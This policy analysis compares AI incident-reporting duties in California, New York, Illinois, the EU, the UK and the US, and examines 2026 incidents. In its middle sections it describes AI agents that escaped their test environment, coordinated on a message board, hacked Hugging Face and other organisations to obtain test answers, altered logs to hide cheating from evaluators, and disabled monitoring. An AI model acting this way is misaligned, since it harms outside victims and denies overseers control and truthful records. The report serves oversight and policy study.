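Incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. If it has reviewed only one or two incidents, keeping the companies anonymous may require leaving out nearly everything useful. Customers and insurers will therefore learn too little from these reports to pressure a particular developer.

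The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. That is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large. Unless a developer expects to be caught, a penalty this small gives it little reason to report an incident that is expensive to disclose. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

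The state has one indirect way to press a developer to fix a safety problem. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it responds to critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can sue if the developer doesn't follow it. A company that promised to suspend a model after a serious incident but kept it running could face a penalty. But each company writes its own framework, so this rule also gives companies a reason to promise less.

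### Protection for employees

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

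If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard should make retaliation riskier for companies.

However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and an engineer outside safety work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also lacks the immunity that Denmark gave pilots and controllers for their own mistakes. The act doesn't stop an employer from punishing a safety engineer for a dangerous error that the engineer made and disclosed, as long as the punishment isn't for the disclosure.

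### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so none of the three laws covers a theft of model weights that injures nobody. The laws differ more in how quickly developers must report and in what the authorities can do.

New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Illinois followed in July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which gives developers 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Both states keep California's 24-hour rule for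 imminent danger.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 72-hour limit considerably shorter than California's 15 days. The gap can be even wider because the deadlines may start at different times. Suppose engineers find strong signs on March 1 that a model has deceived its monitors, and confirm it on March 20. If the first signs justify a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, New York and Illinois would require a report by March 4. If California's courts decide that a company "discovers" an incident only when it confirms it, the California report would be due April 4.

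| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
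| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's new office has the most room to expand its powers. It can write rules to implement the act and may consider extra reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could use this authority to require developers to explain what caused an incident and how they responded. The law doesn't require the office to do this, and such a rule would make developers explain the problem without ordering them to fix it.

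Large developers must also share the cost of running the office, so it will have its own source of funding. This could help it avoid the staff shortage that left warnings unread at the US car safety regulator, if it hires people who understand the reports. Before they can operate in the state, large developers must also file a statement saying who owns them and whom to contact. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for such companies.

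Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the rules on safety frameworks and risk disclosures, explain any material departures and recommend improvements. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

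These rules deal with part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues found with plant auditors in India, but AI developers will still choose and pay their own auditors. The audit requirement also doesn't directly cover the Illinois act's section on incident reporting. An auditor might discover an unreported incident while checking whether a company followed its own framework, but the law doesn't specifically require the auditor to look for one.

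California has no equivalent requirement. Legislators dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, and the state's two later laws on AI auditors, signed in September 2026, don't require developers to get an audit either, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that state officials proposed wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns in November. These proposals are not yet law.

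Federal rules could eventually replace some of these reports. Each state lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state has designated it as at least roughly as strict on incident reporting. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then ignores the federal standard violates state law, so a state could make even voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opt in.

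### Two separate duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical devices. Only the first currently has practical effect.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. Unlike in California, the report must also cover possible corrective measures.

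The article sets no deadline in days, but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, does. Signatories must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach, so it can require a report of a theft that need not be reported to any of the three American states.

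A company that signs the code also agrees to report the cause of the incident, send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it reports quickly and fully enough.

The duty to report has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These last steps are requests under the act, but in practice they come close to binding orders, because ignoring one can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that could mean €600 million.

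Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident to the national authority where it happened, normally within 15 days, but within ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate the incident and assess the risk. Unlike the American laws, Article 73 also requires them to take corrective action, and national authorities can restrict a dangerous system or remove it from the market.

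But amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to.

### Overseers that depend on agreement

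The UK AI Security Institute is a research body within the British government's technology department. It tests advanced models, often before their release, and tells developers about weaknesses it finds. It can ask for access to a model or for details of its safeguards, but it has no statutory power to require either. If a company refuses, the institute can't fine it, obtain the model through a court or block the model's release.

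The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is in a similar position. It makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and can advise them on what it finds. A developer that turns it down breaks no law, but may risk the goodwill of the government, which is also a large customer. A federal executive order on frontier models also sets up a voluntary regime, according to Crowell & Moring.

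Both institutes are weaker than the defence nuclear board, which at least has a legal right to information. An AI company can deny an institute the access it needs to find a fault, and can reject its advice on how to fix one. The institutes may also hesitate to criticise a company publicly if they need its permission to test its next model.

Unlike the state laws, voluntary testing can reveal a dangerous weakness before a model's release, when no reportable incident has occurred, so the developer can fix it before anyone is harmed. This works as long as the developer gives testers access to the model and takes their findings seriously.

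The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on agreement. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but without new legislation that person could only ask companies to honor it. The accord creates no legal duty to report incidents, and a company that abandons it faces embarrassment and political pressure but no penalty.

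### Powers compared

| Authority | Trigger | Deadline | Power to demand more | Power to order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | None under SB 53 | None |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Could require follow-up information by rule | None |
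| Illinois emergency management agency and Attorney General | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Redacted audit reports, from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Office (Article 55) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes, in effect, through requests backed by fines |
| EU national authorities (Article 73, from December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Yes | Yes |
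| UK AI Security Institute | None; tests by agreement | None | Can only ask | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; tests by agreement | None | Can only ask | None |
| Overseer of the White House accord | None in law | None in law | Can only ask | None |

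## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about reporting duties?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. California's reporting law had been in force for just over six months, but state officials said it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The public learned about the attack from the two companies' blog posts, and a compulsory report would have added little to them. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May, and a duty to report those might have prevented the attack.

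### Who knew what, and when

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. They ran on two OpenAI models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one used only for internal research. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability. The agents looked for the test's answers and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

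Much of the timeline below comes from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, so it relies on the company's own account of what its staff knew.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training runs left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
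| July 5 | An alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Responders took the service offline, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| July 8 | Agents reached the public internet | OpenAI's report mentions no alert until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected an intruder but could not tell whose it was |
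| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public and law enforcement |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a review | The public |

Accounts of the attack differ on when it began because they count from different events. OpenAI says that agents first reached the public internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper for legislators, quotes a Politico article in which Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. That count may start with an agent that OpenAI says got past its network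 controls late on July 9. The briefing paper also dates the test to late July, which can't be right because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion by then.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that the company didn't know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its role.

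Each company had held part of the evidence for about a week. If OpenAI had been required to report the July 5 takeover, an official who then read about the attack on Hugging Face might have connected the two. But that would have been only a few days sooner, and the attack was already over.

The August reviews leave questions about OpenAI's conduct unanswered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as June 26 to July 13, which also excludes May. Mission Local adds that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. An investigator with the NTSB's independence could have asked why the test continued after June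 27 and published recommendations based on the answer.

### Did the attack meet California's threshold?

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws. It concluded that three did not apply, because each requires a kind of actual harm that had not occurred, and that it was doubtful whether the fourth did.

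| Category | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights, or their theft or alteration | No, nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophic risk that materialises | No, nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited |
| Loss of control | No, the agents had escaped OpenAI's control but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer | Unclear |

The fourth category applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. This was unclear in July, when Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. The August reports make deception look more likely. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator, and that their written reasoning was explicit about this. According to Mission Local, METR also found that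 agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

The law's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability, so Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably fell outside the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better.

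They expected the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet. Most improvements in AI increase the harm a model could do, and the July attack fell far short of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The attack involved both, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

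California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", 16 days before OpenAI published its findings about altered logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this attack involved reportable deception. The Assembly's briefing paper for the August hearing summarised the law as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omitted deception, the only category that might have applied.

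Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the law requires a report, although the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. The timing supports their objection. California's 15-day reporting period would have ended on August 4, counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI published its detailed findings on deception three weeks after that deadline.

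### What an earlier report could have changed

A report of the attack itself could not have stopped it, because OpenAI discovered its own role a week after the attack ended. The state would also have learned little from the report, because by July 21 OpenAI had published most of the information requested on California's form.

Reporting the earlier warning signs is more promising. The table is based on a hypothetical law that covers unauthorised internet access and the takeover of internal systems, even when nobody is hurt. It applies California's 15-day deadline and the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow.

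| What OpenAI's staff had seen | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access, around May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Suspicious activity, June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Takeover of an internal service, July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. Under a 72-hour deadline, all three reports would have arrived before then, though the last would have left only three days to act. Under a 15-day deadline, only the first would have arrived in time.

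Even a timely report might not have helped. California's office had no power under SB 53 to make OpenAI stop the test. Its staff would also have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed. OpenAI admits in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. But in May, a report that agents were leaving notes for one another might have seemed odd and harmless.

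The duty might have done more good inside OpenAI. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about it in early July. A report that a senior manager had to sign might have alerted them to it. A manager who had to tell the state on June 30 that the test was still running might have asked more questions before letting it continue. But this would have required a form with questions about causes and remedies, which California's form lacks.

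No one outside the company knew about the problem, so no one outside could have issued a safety recommendation. Even with a report, an outside body would have had only six days between the July 5 takeover and the break-in, far less than the NTSB took to issue its urgent recommendations after the 2025 midair collision. Counting from the May warning, it would have had about 46 days.

The advice would also have had to go beyond the fixes OpenAI was already making. By July 6, the company had changed the agents' access to the service and told its supplier about the flaw they had exploited. OpenAI made these fixes quickly, but it restarted the tests the next day, and the agents got out through a different flaw. A useful recommendation would have been to delay restarting the tests until OpenAI understood why its agents were working together to escape.

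### Anthropic finds three intrusions of its own

After OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that its Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to the California State Assembly's briefing paper. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, nine days after the announcement. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

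This is the best example in the AI industry of one company's disclosure helping another find a fault. Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 had given AI developers less reason to check their own tests, because Hugging Face did not know where the attack had come from. Anthropic found the intrusions only after it looked for them, though it might have found them eventually without the disclosure.

OpenAI's announcement was voluntary and, more importantly, public. If OpenAI had sent California a confidential report and told no one else, Anthropic would have learned about the problem only if an official had passed on a warning. California's anonymised yearly summary would have come too late and contained too little detail.

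A reporting deadline would not have helped Anthropic find the intrusions sooner, because the company had nothing to report until its review. Discovery depends on monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to restrain them. A recommendation that every developer re-examine its past tests could have prompted the same review that OpenAI's announcement did. Following it would have taken some staff time but no new equipment, so developers might well have accepted it.

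### Government data in Australia

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also lists attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information among the incidents that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. If those attacks include the Australian case, at least two weeks passed before anyone recognised what had happened.

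Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and was already repairing the damage when OpenAI called. A victim that has not noticed an intrusion depends on the developer to tell it. Until then, it can't close the security gap, check whose records the agents saw or warn those people. An early report would therefore help such a victim more than it helped Hugging Face.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign government, so it would not guarantee that the victim heard anything. KQED points out that California requires companies to disclose data breaches when they are hacked, but no similar rule required a developer whose models did the hacking to disclose it publicly.

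Once the victim knows about the exposure, a recommendation could work well without being compulsory. A health department that learns its database is exposed already has good reason to secure it. The legal duty to report matters for the developer, which may lose customers by admitting what its agents did and gains little when the victim fixes the problem. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations, according to IBTimes UK.

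The public has also learned of some incidents from journalists. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

### California sues

Authorities responded to the July attack with individual demands for information. Fifteen states made a joint demand, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Alabama issued a subpoena in August. California served one at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

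Seven weeks later, on November 16, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it tested them. It also claims that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

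IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 counts cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opened one forbidden web page and a group of agents that broke into another company might each count as one loss of control. The total also depends on how hard OpenAI has looked, and since July it has searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour.

Still, KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports California's claim that the number is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. If that is right, the state's investigation uncovered cases that months of voluntary disclosure had not. Under a standing duty to report loss of control, the state could have learned of these cases as OpenAI discovered them, without having to know what to ask. Eighty reports would also be manageable compared with the thousands that OSHA received in 2015,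 although AI incidents may take much longer to analyse.

California says that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

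Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI has published a lot about the Hugging Face incident, while the state's complaint is largely about incidents the state knows less about. The defence nuclear board had similar trouble with unanswered demands, but California can ask a court to penalise OpenAI and order it to change its practices. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

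The lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own publications, which may make other developers more cautious about what they disclose. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A reporting duty for every large developer would reduce this disadvantage, but companies would still worry that prosecutors might use their reports against them.

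There is little sign so far that legal pressure has stopped OpenAI from disclosing incidents. On September 16, after Bonta announced his investigation, OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even when it was unsure of their significance, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. In early October, after receiving California's subpoena, it disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This may fit SB 53's deception category better than the July attack did, since the agents were in use rather than being tested. But the public can't check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because SB 53 keeps those reports confidential. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

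## Would wider reporting duties for AI developers improve safety or mainly add paperwork?

Two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, California began work on rules that would make developers report such cases. The proposals cover many more incidents and allow much less time to report them. Companies would probably need few hours to write the reports. It is much less certain that officials could understand them and respond usefully.

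### What California's advisers want

On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He also asked about outside evaluators and emergency "kill switches", which were both in a bill he vetoed in 2024.

On November 18, California released the agencies' report, written with advice from four outside experts. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit how far companies let AI systems design their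 successors.

California's plan would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. That requirement would clearly have covered the July attack.

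State officials could also order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

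Most incidents wouldn't justify such an order. An agent that escapes from a test and reads a file on another company's server is out of control, but that is hardly evidence of imminent catastrophe. The state would have to rely on its baseline standards to get ordinary faults corrected. Wiblin says that under the plan, companies would have to prove they complied with them, and a court could make that proof a condition of developing models further.

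### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote to Newsom in October and supported wider incident reporting. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), they wanted reporting to cover cases in which a model gets around its safeguards or acts without permission. They disagreed about how to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers build shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. Anthropic wanted the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a model once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophe.

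Anthropic opposed any requirement to build switches that turn off a whole model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. It preferred disabling a single agent or cutting off a single customer. OpenAI pointed out that there is no universal off button and that a developer can't always switch off copies of an openly released model running on other people's computers.

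Anthropic's proposal and the state's differ mainly in when a judge gets involved. If a court needs five days to decide, a dangerous model could keep running during that time under Anthropic's proposal, while a harmless model could sit idle under the state's.

The letters are good evidence that the largest developers don't expect wider reporting to harm them seriously, but smaller competitors might find the same duties harder to meet, and the letters provide no evidence about them.

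### Where the plan stands

None of this is law yet. In late November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On December 1 he said four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026).

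Newsom has little time to act before he leaves office. The new legislature meets for about two hours on December 7, then breaks until January 4, the day his successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, said a special session before then was unlikely. Becerra has promised "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

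An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin. An urgency measure takes effect on signing but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority. Wiblin says such laws take effect about three months after the session ends, but CalMatters reports that they would take effect immediately.

### What should trigger a report, and what should it contain?

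Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much an incident could teach outsiders about AI risk. They suggest including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a developer wouldn't have to establish either before reporting. They would apply this broad trigger only to short reports that take little effort, and keep narrow categories for more demanding ones. An agency with rulemaking power could later drop types of incident that had become widely understood.

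They also list what officials would need to know about an event like the July attack: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether anything similar had happened before, how long the company took to notice, and when it will restart the tests and with what new safeguards. California's form includes none of these questions, and the one about restarting is the most likely to prevent a repeat.

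Arnold and Llerena think the deadline could be relaxed for many incidents, including the July attack, so that engineers can concentrate on containing the problem. California's advisers want nearly everything reported within 48 hours. The two positions are compatible if the early report is very short. A developer could report within 48 hours what happened, which systems it affected and whether it is still going on, then explain the causes once the emergency is over.

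*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) gives a different reason to collect reports. They can help legislators decide which rules are needed, even if no particular report leads to a repair. Legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The paper recommends that California make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and it lists the method of sorting that information among the early decisions that will matter for years.

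Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices. Applied to California, they show how much the November plan would change:

| Design choice | Current law | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learn about catastrophic risks | Also stop emergencies |
| Who sends and receives reports | Developers and the public report to the Office of Emergency Services | Licensed evaluators also send the state their findings |
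| Type of incident | Four narrow categories | Any loss of control as well |
| How far the risk has turned into harm | Mostly actual harm | Some near misses too |
| Enforcement | Compulsory, with penalties only for large developers | Compulsory, with a shorter deadline |
| Anonymity of reporters | Confidential reports and some whistleblower protection | Protection for contractors and former employees too |
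| Action after a report | Officials review it and may pass it on | Officials can also order an emergency shutdown |

These choices affect one another. If California included near misses but left the last row unchanged, it would receive many more reports that it could only file or forward.

CSET's hybrid scheme combines several reporting channels because different people notice different problems. Only a developer is likely to know that an agent escaped from an internal test, but a customer may be the first to see a released model cause harm. California already has much of this scheme, since Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and the public can report in confidence. But the state lacks the independent board that CSET would put in charge of investigations. Under the November plan, Cal OES would investigate after a shutdown, so the state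 would be examining an emergency in which it had intervened.

### How much paperwork?

Nobody knows how many reports a wide duty would produce, so the figures here are invented. Suppose developers send 1,000 short notices a year, which take two hours each, and write full accounts of the 100 most serious incidents, which take 40 hours each. That makes 6,000 hours a year across the whole industry, or the work of three full-time employees at 2,000 hours each.

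California could plausibly receive a thousand notices a year. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a dozen developers each reported 80 such cases in a year, the state would receive 960 notices.

A lower threshold would increase the number of reports, and involving lawyers would add time to each one, here 10 hours for a notice and 100 for a full account.

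| Reports per year | Staff needed without lawyers | Staff needed with lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 notices, 100 full accounts | 3 | 13 |
| 10,000 notices, 100 full accounts | 12 | 67 |
| 10,000 notices, 1,000 full accounts | 30 | 130 |

Either change alone would leave the burden tolerable for an industry of this size, but the two are likely to happen together because a vague threshold with a heavy penalty encourages both.

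At $300 an hour, the lightest version costs $1.8 million a year and the heaviest $78 million. California's law treats $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe. Preventing one catastrophe of that size would cover the cost of the lightest version for about 550 years, or the heaviest for about 13. Preventing smaller incidents as well would make either version easier to justify.

The estimate leaves out the time spent investigating. If each full account required 400 hours of engineers' time, 100 accounts would add 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 staff, although a careful company would do much of that work anyway. The estimate also leaves out timing. Two hours is little over a year, but it matters if it is taken from the only engineer who knows how to stop an attack in progress.

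### The case against a wider duty

Besides the cost, opponents can point to the number of governments asking for reports. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz called a patchwork of state AI standards "cataclysmic". California, New York and Illinois now share a definition of a critical safety incident, but they would no longer do so if California widened its own. A developer whose agents broke into another company could then have to report to California within 48 hours and to the EU within five days, without being sure whether New York and Illinois required a report within 72 hours.

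Governments could remove most of the extra work of overlapping reports by adopting common forms, without agreeing on everything else. Suppose the 6,000 hours cover one authority, and reporting to each of three others takes an extra half hour per notice and five hours per full account. That would add 3,000 hours, compared with 18,000 if the developer had to write every report from scratch for all four.

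Litigation is a more serious worry, because prosecutors and victims' lawyers could use a company's reports against it. Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them obtain the logs and emails behind it. That would reduce the legal risk of reporting without giving the company immunity for the incident. Not reporting carries legal risk too, since California accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents.

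Companies might also challenge the law itself. Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, that it reaches beyond California's borders, or that its shutdown power denies them due process. A short factual notice is probably easier to defend than an order to switch off a product. Putting the reporting duty in a separate bill might protect it if a court blocked the other provisions.

When California passed its current law in 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could slow innovation and concentrate power in the largest companies. The Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, thought it could discourage startups. For now, the reporting duty exempts nearly all startups because it applies only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. But some compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. A monitoring system that costs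 $1 million a year takes 0.2 percent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, and 0.005 percent for one earning $20 billion. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers will cross the threshold unless legislators raise it.

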